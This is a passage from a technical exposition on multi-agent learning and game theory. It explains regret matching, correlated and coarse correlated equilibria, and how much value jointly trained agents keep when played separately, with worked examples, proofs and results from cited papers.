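1. It chooses an action at the same time as the others and then sees what they chose.
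2. For each action k, it adds up what it would have earned by playing k in every round so far, assuming that the others would have played as they did.
3. It subtracts what it actually earned and divides by the number of rounds. The result is its average regret for not having played k.
4. In the next round, it chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets.

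In symbols, after t rounds the player calculates

Dₜ(k) = (1/t) Σ [uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)], summed over rounds 1 to t

and then plays k with probability

pₜ₊₁(k) = Dₜ(k)⁺ / Σ Dₜ(k′)⁺, with the sum taken over all actions k′

where x⁺ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. If no action has positive regret, the player may choose any action.

Suppose both drivers go in rounds 1 and 4 and both yield in rounds 2 and 3. Row has earned 0 + 6 + 6 + 0 = 12. Always yielding would have earned 2 + 6 + 6 + 2 = 16, and always going would have earned 0 + 7 + 7 + 0 = 14. Row's regrets are therefore 4/4 = 1 for yielding and 2/4 = 0.5 for going, so in round 5 it yields with probability 2/3 and goes with probability 1/3.

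This rule measures external regret because it compares the player's record with fixed actions. Hart and Mas-Colell show that in the long run, a player using the rule earns on average at least as much as any fixed action would have earned, whatever the others do. Hannan proved in 1957 that a procedure with this property exists. When every player's external regret falls to zero, the frequencies of joint actions approach the set of CCEs.

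To reach correlated equilibrium, the players need a finer measure. Hart and Mas-Colell's main procedure uses conditional regret, which compares actions only over the rounds in which the player chose j:

Dₜ(j, k) = (1/t) Σ [uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)], summed over the rounds in which player i played j

If the player's last action was j, it switches to k with probability Dₜ(j, k)⁺/μ and otherwise plays j again. The constant μ is large enough that there is always some chance of staying with j. In the example above, the row player went in round 4. Its conditional regret for not yielding in the rounds when it went is (2 + 2)/4 = 1, so with μ = 20 it switches to yielding with probability 0.05. If all players use this procedure, the frequencies of joint actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one.

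Moulin and Vial's game shows the difference between external and conditional regret. Suppose the players cycle through (top, left), (middle, centre) and (bottom, right). Row averages 4, which is more than any fixed action would have earned, so it has no external regret. But playing top instead of bottom would have earned it 2 more in a third of the rounds, so its conditional regret is 2/3. A learner with no external regret can thus keep playing a strictly dominated action. Only vanishing conditional regret guarantees that learners give up such actions, including sabotage in the stag hunt.

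The chance of repeating an action matters too. Suppose two players of the coordination game always switch when they regret their last action. If they start with different actions, both switch every time and never match. Each averages 0 but would have averaged 1/2 by always playing a. Their actions are strongly correlated, but the result isn't a correlated equilibrium. In Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, one player eventually switches while the other stays, and they match.

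Convergence to the set of correlated equilibria doesn't mean that the frequencies settle on one member of the set. Under this procedure, they either converge to a pure Nash equilibrium or keep leaving the set as they approach it. They can't converge to Aumann's one-third distribution, for example. Its obedience conditions all hold strictly, so they would also hold for any frequencies close enough to it. The players would then have no positive regret and would keep repeating their last actions, which would move the frequencies away.

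### How history replaces the mediator

In each round of these procedures, the players choose independently and without a mediator. Their choices still become correlated over time because they all respond to the same history. Hart and Mas-Colell call this history a "natural coordination device" and say that such procedures therefore can't be expected to always lead to Nash equilibrium, which requires independent choices.

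Suppose two drivers have learned to take turns. In odd rounds row yields and column goes, and in even rounds they do the reverse. Each driver alternates between 2 and 7, averaging 4.5. Always yielding would have earned 6 in half the rounds and 2 in the other half, an average of 4. Always going would have earned 7 and 0, an average of 3.5. So neither driver has external regret, and because the game has only two actions, neither has conditional regret.

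The joint frequencies over many rounds are the same as with the traffic light:

| | Column yields | Column goes |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 0 | 1/2 |
| Row goes | 1/2 | 0 |

In each round, the joint distribution is a product, since each driver plays one action with certainty. The average of the odd and even rounds isn't a product. Each driver goes half the time, so if they chose independently at that rate, both would go in a quarter of the rounds. Drivers who take turns never both go, because each uses the previous round as its signal.

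Regret matching wouldn't keep up this alternation, because players with no positive regret repeat their last action. The drivers need a rule such as "do the opposite of what you did last time". Imperfect turn-taking also correlates play. Suppose row yields with probability 0.9 in odd rounds and 0.1 in even rounds, and column does the reverse. They choose independently in each round, so both yield with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and both go with the same probability. Yield–go has probability 0.81 in odd rounds and 0.01 in even rounds, an average of 0.41, and so does go–yield. Each driver yields half the time overall, so independent play with the same frequencies would give each outcome probability 0.25.

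The general formula averages the product distributions of the individual rounds. If player i plays action sᵢ with probability πᵢᵗ(sᵢ) in round t, the average distribution after T rounds is

μᵀ(s) = (1/T) Σ Πᵢ πᵢᵗ(sᵢ), summed over rounds 1 to T

where Πᵢ means the product over all players. This average is itself a product if, for example, the players use the same strategies in every round. If their strategies change together, it usually isn't.

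Morrill and colleagues use this average to connect regret with equilibrium. If a mediator draws its recommendations from μᵀ, a player's expected gain from a deviation φ is the average, over the T rounds, of what φ would have gained in each round. This is the player's average regret for not having used φ. If this regret is at most ε for every allowed deviation and every player, the record of play is a mediated equilibrium up to an error of ε, and no one has to design a mediator because the past rounds serve as one.

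The players don't need to see one another's actions. Hart and Mas-Colell describe a version in which each player knows only its own past actions and payoffs. The player estimates what another action would have earned by looking at the rounds in which it played that action, and the joint frequencies of play still converge to the set of correlated equilibria. Agents that learn only from their own rewards can therefore become correlated too.

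In some games the frequencies of learned play never settle down. Morrill and colleagues cite a 1964 paper by Lloyd Shapley, whose best-known example has two players with three actions each. Row gets 1 for matching column's action, column gets 1 for playing the next action after row's (with 1 following 3), and all other payoffs are 0. The players use fictitious play, which means each always chooses a best reply to the other's past frequencies. If both start with action 1, column moves to 2, row follows, column moves to 3, and the cycle continues. Each stage lasts longer than the last because the frequencies take more and more rounds to change. In every round, one player or the other gets 1, whereas at the game's only Nash equilibrium, where each action has probability 1/3, both get 0 in a third of the rounds. Each player's own frequencies also keep oscillating, so the marginal strategies they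 end up with depend on when training stops.

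## What remains when correlated strategies are played separately

When an agent leaves its training partners, it also leaves behind the light, the mediator or the shared history that correlated their play. What it can still play is its marginal strategy, which keeps only its own action frequencies. If μ(s) is the probability of the joint action s, player i's marginal strategy plays action k with probability

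sᵢ(k) = Σ μ(k, s₋ᵢ), summed over all combinations s₋ᵢ of the other players' actions

In a table of joint probabilities, the row totals are the row player's marginal strategy, and the column totals are the column player's.

MacQueen and Wright point out that an agent trained by self-play has to extract this strategy before it can face new partners. It could then keep learning and perhaps become correlated with them too. MacQueen and Wright study fixed strategies because a guarantee for a fixed strategy also covers the first rounds of an agent that keeps learning, which matter most where early mistakes are dangerous.

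### Four pairs of agents after separation

In the coordination game, losing the light halves each agent's payoff from 1 to 1/2 but leaves the agents in the fair-coin equilibrium.

In Aumann's distribution for the crossing game, each driver yields in two of the three equally likely outcomes, so the marginal strategy yields with probability 2/3. Two drivers who do this independently produce these frequencies:

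| | Column yields | Column goes |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| Row goes | 2/9 | 1/9 |

This is the game's mixed equilibrium, so each driver gets 14/3 instead of 5, and again neither gains by changing.

With the fair traffic light, by contrast, the separated strategies are not in equilibrium, even though both come from the same correlated equilibrium. Each driver goes half the time, so after separation all four outcomes have probability 1/4, and each driver gets (6 + 2 + 7 + 0)/4 = 3.75 instead of 4.5. A driver who switched to always yielding would get (6 + 2)/2 = 4.

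MacQueen and Wright give another example of this kind. Two players want to match but prefer different matches, and a mismatch costs both of them 1. (Their published table labels both rows a. The lower one should be b.)

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays a | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Row plays b | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |

If both players follow a fair coin that both can see, they always match and average 0.5 each. If each tosses their own coin, they match half the time and average −0.25 each. Against an opponent who tosses a coin, the row player could average 0 by always playing a, and the column player could average 0 by always playing b.

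| Game and signal | Payoff with the signal | Payoff after separation | Best fixed action | Incentive to deviate after separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game, light | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Crossing game, Aumann's distribution | 5 | 14/3 | 14/3 | 0 |
| Crossing game, traffic light | 4.5 | 3.75 | 4 | 0.25 |
| MacQueen and Wright's game, shared coin | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

### Why only some pairs stay in equilibrium

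The column for the best fixed action needs no label saying whether the signal is on or off, because with two players it makes no difference. Suppose the row driver always yields. It ignores the light, so all that matters to it is how often the column driver yields, and the column driver yields half the time with or without the light. In general, a player that always plays k against player j gets

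dᵢ(k) = Σ sⱼ(l) uᵢ(k, l), summed over player j's actions l

This formula contains only player j's marginal strategy, and separation leaves that unchanged.

What does change is the payoff from following one's own strategy. After separation, player i plays each action k with probability sᵢ(k), whatever its partner does, so its payoff is Σ sᵢ(k) dᵢ(k). That is an average of the fixed-action payoffs, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), on the other hand, following the signal earns at least as much as any fixed action. So for either player in any two-player CCE,

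payoff with the signal ≥ payoff of the best fixed action ≥ payoff after separation

Separation therefore never helps either player. It destroys the equilibrium exactly when the right-hand inequality is strict for at least one player. The two sides of that inequality are equal only if every action the player uses ties for best fixed action. For a driver at the traffic light, yielding earns 4 and going earns 3.5. The driver uses both, so its average payoff is below 4 and the equilibrium is lost. In Aumann's distribution, both actions earn 14/3, so the equilibrium survives.

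One can run this test on training records, without separating the agents, by calculating what each action would have earned if the agent had always played it and checking whether these payoffs are equal for the actions it actually uses. They often are in symmetric games, but a small change to one of the game's payoffs can make them differ.

Playing correlated strategies separately can give agents an incentive to deviate while reducing their payoffs only slightly. In the crossing game, the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff tells both drivers to yield half the time and gives each of them 5.25. After separation, each driver yields with probability 3/4 and gets about 5.06. This is not an equilibrium, because a driver who always went would earn 5.25, but the drivers lose less than 4% of their payoff and still do better than in the mixed equilibrium. The agents in the coordination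 game, by contrast, stay in equilibrium but lose half their payoff.

A CCE that isn't a correlated equilibrium can leave agents with worse strategies. In Moulin and Vial's game, players who follow the mediator get 4 each. Under their marginal strategies, each player chooses each action a third of the time. After separation, the row player therefore gets the average of its nine payoffs in the table, 19/9 (about 2.1), but would earn 8/3 (about 2.7) by always playing top. It also plays bottom, a strictly dominated action, in a third of the rounds.

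The same thing happens in Markov games, where the players' actions determine both the rewards and the next state. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) constructs a CCE in which, at one state, each of two players plays action 0 with probability 4/5 and action 1 with probability 1/5, and one of them wants to match the other. If they choose independently, they match with probability (4/5)² + (1/5)² = 17/25. If the player who wants to match always played action 0 instead, they would match with probability 20/25.

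In two-player zero-sum games, separation never destroys the equilibrium, as MacQueen (2023), in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium*, shows.

MacQueen and Wright measure vulnerability from the payoff that the marginal strategies earn against one another, so it excludes the loss from playing without the signal. For a driver from the traffic-light equilibrium, the worst partner is one who always goes, which leaves the driver with (2 + 0)/2 = 1. The driver's vulnerability is therefore 3.75 − 1 = 2.75, but its total loss from the 4.5 it earned in training is 4.5 − 1 = 3.5.

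### With three or more players

In games with three or more players, the payoff to a fixed action can also change, because the other players' actions are no longer correlated with one another.

Suppose players 1 and 2 play the coordination game with the light. Player 3 can wait, which always pays 0.4, or bet on a mismatch, which pays 1 if players 1 and 2 fail to match and 0 if they match. While the light works, they always match, so player 3 waits. When it goes off, they fail to match half the time, so betting would earn player 3 an average of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for waiting. Players 1 and 2 are still in equilibrium with each other, and player 3's strategy was never correlated with anything because player 3 always waited. But player 3's incentive to deviate is now 0.1.

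A third player can also gain from separation, which neither player can do in a two-player CCE. If player 3's only action were to bet on a mismatch, its payoff would rise from 0 to 1/2 when the light went off. With a third player, therefore, what a fixed action would have earned in training does not reliably predict what it will earn afterwards.

### How much correlation is there?

With any number of players, separation does little harm if the joint distribution was already close to a product. Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning*, turn this into a bound. They measure the distance from a product by the total correlation,

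I(μ) = Σ μ(s) log [μ(s) / Πᵢ sᵢ(sᵢ)], summed over all joint actions s with positive probability

where Πᵢ sᵢ(sᵢ) is the probability that s would have if every player used its marginal strategy independently. Total correlation is zero if μ is a product and positive otherwise. With two players it equals their mutual information, which is how much one player's action reveals about the other's.

At the traffic light, two outcomes each have probability 1/2, and each would have probability 1/4 under independent play. The total correlation is 2 × 1/2 × log(2) = log 2, or about 0.693 in natural logarithms. Aumann's distribution has a lower total correlation, about 0.174, because a driver told to yield still doesn't know what the other will do.

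The bound also uses the CCE gap, which is the most any player could gain by committing to a fixed action while the others go on following the signal. A distribution is a CCE if this gap is zero or negative. (The paper has "non-negative" at this point, which is a slip.) If the gap is γ, the total correlation is at most ε, and no payoff is larger than M in absolute value, then after separation

largest incentive to deviate ≤ γ + 2M√(2ε)

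The proof goes as follows:

1. Pinsker's inequality limits how far the joint distribution can be from the product of its marginals. If one adds up the absolute differences in probability over all joint actions, the sum is at most √(2ε).
2. A player's payoff from following its own strategy therefore changes by at most M√(2ε).
3. If one player switches to a fixed action, the total correlation can't rise, so the payoff to that fixed action also changes by at most M√(2ε).
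4. Before separation, the best fixed action gained at most γ. Adding the two changes gives the bound.

Sychrovský and colleagues write "log" without a base, but Pinsker's inequality takes this form with natural logarithms. In the traffic light example, the four differences in probability are 1/4 each and add up to 1, so √(2ε) must be at least 1. With natural logarithms, ε = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and √(2ε) ≈ 1.18, which satisfies the inequality. Base 10 would give ε ≈ 0.301 and √(2ε) ≈ 0.78, making the inequality false. Base 2 would give a true but weaker bound.

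For the traffic light, M = 7 and γ = 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, so the bound is −0.5 + 14 × 1.18, or about 16. The true incentive to deviate is 0.25, and no incentive in this game could exceed 7, because all the payoffs lie between 0 and 7. The bound can be tightened in two ways. Subtracting 3.5 from every payoff halves M without changing any incentive. With two players, the payoffs to fixed actions don't change, so step 3 isn't needed and the factor of 2 disappears. Together these lower the bound to about 3.6, which is still over fourteen times the true incentive.

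Most of the remaining slack is in step 2, which assumes that all the shifted probability moves between the best and the worst payoff. Total correlation depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on their payoffs. The coordination game with its light, the traffic light, and MacQueen and Wright's game with its shared coin all have a total correlation of ln 2, but after separation the incentives to deviate are 0, 0.25 and 0.25, respectively. The bound is informative only when very little correlation is left. To guarantee an incentive of at most 0.01 in the crossing game, with M = 3.5 and γ = 0, the general formula requires a total correlation of about one millionth.

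### Training a learner to leave little correlation

Sychrovský and colleagues use total correlation as something to minimise. They start from regret matching and add a neural network that predicts the next round's regrets. In each round the learner does the following:

1. For each action k, it takes the accumulated regret R(k) and adds the network's prediction p(k).
2. It plays k with probability proportional to (R(k) + p(k))⁺.
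3. It observes what each action would have earned in that round and updates R(k).
4. The network makes new predictions from the latest regrets, the accumulated regrets and a description of the decision the player faces.

Earlier work had shown that as long as the predictions are bounded, accumulated regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, however wrong the predictions are, so play still approaches the set of CCEs. The predictions can therefore be used to reduce correlation. Sychrovský and colleagues train the network on games drawn from a chosen family. They let the learner play each game for 32 rounds, calculate the total correlation of its play so far after every round, and adjust the network to reduce the average. They call this meta-learning because they are training a learning algorithm.

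Games with several moves have too many complete strategies for this calculation. For those games, they compare how often play reaches each possible ending with how often it would if every player independently used its average strategy, and prove the same kind of bound.

The smallest test is a variant of Shapley's game, where best replies cycle through six of the nine outcomes. If each of the six has probability 1/6, both players get 1/2 on average, and this distribution is a CCE. Each player's marginal strategy then gives every action probability 1/3, which happens to be the Nash equilibrium of the original game, with payoffs of 1/3. The variant removes this coincidence by paying both players η when row plays its first action and column its third, an outcome outside the cycle. For η up to 1/2, the uniform distribution over the cycle is still a CCE, but if both players use their marginal strategies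 separately, either could gain 2η/9 by deviating. At η = 1/2, the only Nash equilibrium has probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 for row's actions and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for column's.

They drew 64 such games, with η spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, and ran each algorithm for 16,384 rounds. The table gives the share of games in which the incentive to deviate from the players' average strategies, played independently, was below each threshold at some point. The "plus" versions update the players in turn instead of all at once, among other changes. Hedge is a standard no-regret algorithm.

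| Algorithm | Below 0.01 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret matching | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Regret matching, plus | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Predictive regret matching | 1 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Smooth predictive regret matching | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Hedge | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Meta-learned | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Meta-learned, plus | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.09 for the plus version of regret matching is no better than the result of playing every action equally often. Uniform play has an incentive to deviate below 0.01 whenever η is below 0.045, which is true in 9% of the games. The learner has ended up with the cycle's marginal strategies or with strategies that are no better.

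The paper's conclusion that all the earlier algorithms fail to find the Nash equilibrium reliably holds at the strictest threshold, but Hedge and smooth predictive regret matching reached 0.001 in every game, and Hedge beat the standard meta-learned version at 0.00001. The plus version of the meta-learned algorithm was the clear success, reaching the strictest threshold in all 64 games after training on runs of only 32 rounds.

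The second test uses Leduc poker, a small poker game with two rounds of betting. Ordinary two-player Leduc is zero-sum, so Sychrovský and colleagues changed the rules to return only part of the bets after a tie. Within 262,144 rounds, the meta-learned plus version brought the incentive to deviate below 0.00001 in 96% of these games, and the best earlier algorithm did so in 16%. These percentages use the lowest value at any checkpoint. Averaged over the games, the incentives to deviate were similar for all the algorithms, so the meta-learned ones often passed close to an equilibrium without staying there. The researchers suspect that 32 rounds of training were too few for such long runs. To get the benefit, a user would have to calculate the incentive to deviate at each checkpoint and keep the best one.

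Training and testing for three-player Leduc used the same game. The lowest incentive to deviate was 0.001, compared with 0.004 for the best earlier algorithm. Exact methods are no use here because each player has about 10⁴⁷² pure strategies.

The training doesn't carry over to other families of games. Learners trained on games with η between 0 and 1/2 still approached a CCE when run on games with η between −1 and 0, but they no longer approached a Nash equilibrium.

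In Shapley's original game, the Nash equilibrium also gives a lower training payoff, 1/3 per player instead of the 1/2 each would get from the cycle. But agents that will have to play separately can't keep that 1/2 anyway, so a training score of 1/3 more accurately predicts their later payoff.

### Why no such method works in every game

Sychrovský and colleagues guarantee that their learner reaches a CCE, but not that the CCE has little correlation. If a learner could quickly bring both its regret and its total correlation close to zero in every game, its average strategies would be close to a Nash equilibrium by the bound above. Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient method can do it in every game. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method,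 and a PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. CCEs, in contrast, are easy to compute. A learner for one family of games can avoid this difficulty if the games in that family are easier.

The record of T rounds of no-regret learning is a mixture of T product distributions, which *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (2024) calls T-sparse. A 1-sparse coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a single product distribution, and so a Nash equilibrium. In 2023, *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria* listed as an open question how hard it is to find a CCE that mixes just two product distributions. *Computational Lower Bounds for Regret Minimization in Normal-Form Games* (2024) then gave strong evidence that sparse correlated equilibria are hard to compute for a broad range of small T, even if the players know the whole game and can coordinate before they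 start. Learners seem to reach correlated equilibria easily because they can spread their play over many different rounds, which also creates the correlation.

Limited information is another obstacle, one that unlimited computing power would not remove. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a learning process uncoupled if the way each player adjusts its strategy can depend on its own payoffs and on what the others do, but not on the others' payoff functions. Regret matching is uncoupled, and so is any process in which agents learn only from their own rewards. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled process of a certain smooth kind converges to the Nash equilibrium in every game that has exactly one.

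One of their examples has three players with two actions each. Every player wants to choose differently from the next one, and player 3's next is player 1. Player i gets aᵢ if it plays its first action while the next player plays its second, 1 for the opposite mismatch, and 0 for a match. All the aᵢ are close to 1. At equilibrium, player 1 has to make player 3 indifferent, so it plays its first action with probability a₃/(1 + a₃). Its equilibrium strategy therefore depends on player 3's payoffs, which its learning rule can't use. The contradiction takes four steps:

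1. If every aᵢ is 1, each player plays its first action with probability 1/2 at equilibrium.
2. Change player 1's probability to some y near 1/2 and leave the others at 1/2. In the game with a₃ = y/(1 − y), this is the equilibrium, so a process that converges there must leave player 1 where it is.
3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so its rule must also leave it at y in the original game.
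4. Player 1 therefore never corrects its own displacement, and neither do the others. In the matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium, every diagonal entry is zero, so the eigenvalues add up to zero. But for play to return to the equilibrium, all of them need negative real parts, which would make their sum negative.

Some uncoupled processes, such as regret matching on conditional regrets, do reach correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell sum up the contrast in a half-serious law that "there must be some coordination either in the equilibrium concept or in the dynamic."

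The theorem covers only players who adjust smoothly and respond only to current strategies. Uncoupled players can reach equilibrium if they experiment randomly and have some memory. Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that remembering the last two rounds is enough to reach a pure Nash equilibrium if the game has one. But *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that with n players and two actions each, any uncoupled process needs a number of rounds exponential in n to get within some fixed distance of equilibrium in the worst case.

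The theorem also does not apply to a developer who trains all the agents together and knows all their payoffs. Such a developer could compute one Nash equilibrium and move every strategy straight towards it, but would again face the difficulty of computing an equilibrium. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) reports games in which no learning process converges to the Nash equilibria. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, object that this proof relies on a game with unusual numerical coincidences and on a very strict definition of convergence. Without those assumptions, convergent processes exist, including the one that moves straight towards a chosen equilibrium, but the two families they describe take too much computation at every step. They conjecture that this is true of every process that converges in all games, unless PPAD problems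 are easy to solve, and they explain why the conjecture may be hard to prove.

Some special families of games can also avoid the information problem. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's own payoffs determine its opponent's, so an uncoupled learner has information about both players' payoffs. The same is true of the variants of Shapley's game, because both players get the same η. This may partly explain why the meta-learned algorithm does well on the family it was trained on and fails outside it.

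### When play settles on one profile

In some runs, each agent's strategy stops changing. Play in every later round then follows the same product distribution, and the average distribution over all rounds approaches it. The average's total correlation goes to zero, so the agents can be separated and recombined without loss. If the players' regret also vanishes, the fixed profile is a Nash equilibrium.

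This applies to the strategies the agents end with, which may differ from their averages over the run. Suppose two drivers, row and column, take turns going for 1,000 rounds, and then row yields and column goes for the next 9,000. Over the whole run, row goes 5% of the time and column goes 95% of the time. If they play those averages independently, they crash in 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% of rounds, but if they play their final strategies, they never crash.

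Convergence doesn't remove the mismatch between runs, though. Hart and Mas-Colell list potential games among the families in which uncoupled learning can be guaranteed to reach the set of Nash equilibria. The coordination game is a potential game, and it has three such equilibria. Suppose that half of all training runs in the crossing game end with row yielding and column going, and the other half end with the reverse. Across these runs, each driver averages 4.5 and the two never crash. If a row driver from one run is then paired with a column driver from another, the four combinations are equally likely, and each driver gets 3.75 on average.

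The separated drivers got this same payoff after losing the traffic light, and for the same reason. The random numbers at the start of training act as a fair coin flip that drivers share within a run but not across runs. Within any single run, the total correlation is zero, so training to minimise it there has nothing to correct. The ln 2 of correlation appears only when the runs are pooled, and crashes occur only between drivers from different runs.

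## Games in which separated strategies keep their value

The bound from total correlation is informative only when the players' actions are almost independent. In some games, separation does no harm however strongly the actions are correlated. In the zero-sum table with the actions top, middle and bottom, the row player gets 2 whenever it plays top or middle and the column player plays left or centre. Suppose a light tells the players to play (top, left) half the time and (middle, centre) the other half. Each player can then infer the other's action from its own. If the light is removed and each player tosses its own coin to choose between the same two actions, they sometimes play (top, centre) or (middle, left), but the row player still gets 2 every time and neither player can gain by changing its strategy.

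### Two-player zero-sum games

Training rarely reaches an exact equilibrium, so a useful theorem must allow for a small error. In an ε-CCE, no player can gain more than ε by committing to a fixed action. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently and none can gain more than ε by changing strategy. MacQueen proves that in a two-player zero-sum game, the marginal strategies of an ε-CCE form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium.

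For player i, let wᵢ be the payoff from following the signal, vᵢ the payoff after separation, and bᵢ the payoff of the best fixed action. With two players, bᵢ is the same before and after separation.

1. In an ε-CCE, bᵢ ≤ wᵢ + ε for each player.
2. The payoff after separation is an average of fixed-action payoffs, so vᵢ ≤ bᵢ ≤ wᵢ + ε. Neither player can gain more than ε from separation.
3. One player's loss is the other's gain, so neither player can lose more than ε either. In particular, v₁ ≥ w₁ − ε.
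4. Player 1's incentive to deviate after separation is therefore b₁ − v₁ ≤ (w₁ + ε) − (w₁ − ε) = 2ε, and the same holds for player 2.

Step 3 fails in the crossing game, where both drivers lose 0.75 when the traffic light goes off.

The factor of 2 is necessary. In matching pennies, let row get 1 for a match and column get 1 for a mismatch, and suppose that training ends with these frequencies:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
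|---|---|---|
| Row plays a | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Row plays b | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Row gets 0.6 and would get 0.7 by always playing action a. Column gets 0.4 and would get 0.5 from either action. Each could gain 0.1, so this is a 0.1-CCE. After separation, row plays action a 50% of the time and column plays it 70% of the time, so row gets 0.5. It could still get 0.7, so its incentive to deviate is now 0.2.

If two learners each finish training with an average regret of at most ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. Each strategy's vulnerability, the most it can lose when the opponent changes strategy, is also at most 2ε, because in these games that loss equals the opponent's incentive to deviate.

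### Games built from two-player games

In games with more than two players, a constant total payoff doesn't guarantee that separated strategies keep their value. MacQueen (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability*, points out that adding a dummy player can make any game zero-sum. Suppose an insurer with no choices to make pays the two drivers in the crossing game whatever they earn. The three payoffs always add up to zero, but the drivers still lose their equilibrium when the light stops working.

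The proof does extend to games made up of two-player games. In a polymatrix game, each player chooses one strategy and uses it in a separate game against each of the others. Its payoff is the sum

uᵢ(s) = Σ uᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ), summed over the other players j

If player i always plays k, its expected payoff is

bᵢ(k) = Σⱼ Σₗ sⱼ(l) uᵢⱼ(k, l), summed over the other players j and their actions l

The formula includes each opponent's marginal strategy but not how the opponents' actions are related. Separation therefore leaves the payoff of every fixed action unchanged, as it does with two players. The payoff of the player who bet on a mismatch between two others isn't a sum of this kind, because a mismatch depends on both opponents' actions together.

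Suppose the payoffs of all n players also add up to the same number c whatever they do, which makes the game a constant-sum polymatrix game. Let bᵢ again be the payoff of player i's best fixed action. In an ε-CCE, bᵢ ≤ wᵢ + ε for every player. Adding these inequalities gives

Σ bᵢ ≤ Σ wᵢ + nε = c + nε = Σ vᵢ + nε

so the players' incentives to deviate after separation, bᵢ − vᵢ, add up to at most nε. None of them is negative, so no single one exceeds nε. The marginal strategies are an nε-Nash equilibrium, and for an exact CCE they are an exact Nash equilibrium. Cai, Candogan and colleagues proved the exact version in 2016, and MacQueen and Wright added the version with an error.

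### Large crowds

A similar result holds in some games with very many players. In a mean-field game, the players are identical and so numerous that no single one affects the others. In the simplest version, each player acts once, and its payoff depends on its own action and the share of players choosing each action. In *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games*, Muller, Elie and colleagues (2022) define a CCE for such games as one in which the shares are drawn at random, each player receives a recommended action consistent with them, and no player gains by committing to a fixed action instead. They show that several learning algorithms approach a CCE in every game in their framework, whereas known methods for finding a Nash equilibrium typically need an extra condition.

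One such condition is monotonicity, which roughly means that actions pay less as they become more popular. Let r(x, ν) be the expected payoff of a player who uses the mixed strategy x when the crowd's shares are ν. The game is monotonic if, for any two sets of shares μ and ν,

r(ν, ν) − r(μ, ν) ≤ r(ν, μ) − r(μ, μ)

In a one-shot monotonic game, averaging the shares over the signal gives a Nash equilibrium, provided that payoffs change continuously with the shares:

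1. Let μ be the random shares chosen by the signal and μ̄ their average. Averaged over the signal, the right-hand side of the inequality is what a player would gain by ignoring the signal and playing ν. In a CCE this isn't positive.
2. The average of the left-hand side, r(ν, ν) − r(μ̄, ν), isn't positive either. So μ̄ does at least as well as ν in a crowd that plays ν.
3. Now let ν be a crowd in which almost everyone plays μ̄ and a tiny share plays some action k. By step 2, k earns no more than μ̄ in this crowd. As the tiny share shrinks to zero, it follows that no action beats μ̄ in a crowd that plays μ̄.

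For example, suppose drivers choose between roads A and B, and each driver's payoff is 1 minus the share of drivers on the same road. A signal sends either 60% or 40% of the drivers down road A, with equal probability, and the rest down road B. Drivers who follow the signal average 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, but a driver who always took road A would average 0.5, so the signal isn't a CCE. The only CCE in this game is a fixed 50–50 split.

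### An equilibrium that isn't safe

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees its payoff against every opponent. This guarantee doesn't carry over to constant-sum polymatrix games. MacQueen and Wright show this with a three-player game called Offense-Defense. Player 0 can relax or defend. Players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack each other. Player 0 plays this game against each attacker:

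| | Attacker attacks player 0 | Attacker attacks the other attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Player 0 relaxes | −β, β | 0, 0 |
| Player 0 defends | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The attackers also play a game against each other. An attacker who goes after player 0 is exposed to the other one:

| | Player 2 attacks 0 | Player 2 attacks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 attacks 0 | 0, 0 | −β, β |
| Player 1 attacks 2 | β, −β | 0, 0 |

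Adding up the two-player games gives the total payoffs when player 0 relaxes:

| | Player 0 | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 attack each other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 attacks 0, 2 attacks 1 | −β | 0 | β |
| Both attack 0 | −2β | β | β |

The profile (relax, attack 2, attack 1) is an equilibrium. If player 1 attacked player 0 instead, it would win β from player 0 and lose β to player 2, for no net gain. The same is true of player 2. Player 0 wouldn't gain by defending, because nobody is attacking it. But if players 1 and 2 both attack player 0, they no longer attack each other, so each gains β and player 0 loses 2β. Player 0's vulnerability in this equilibrium is therefore 2β.

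Player 0 could have avoided this loss without lowering its equilibrium payoff. The profile (defend, attack 2, attack 1) is also an equilibrium with payoffs of 0, and it leaves player 0 with a vulnerability of 0. Training based only on regret does not favor this equilibrium over the other.

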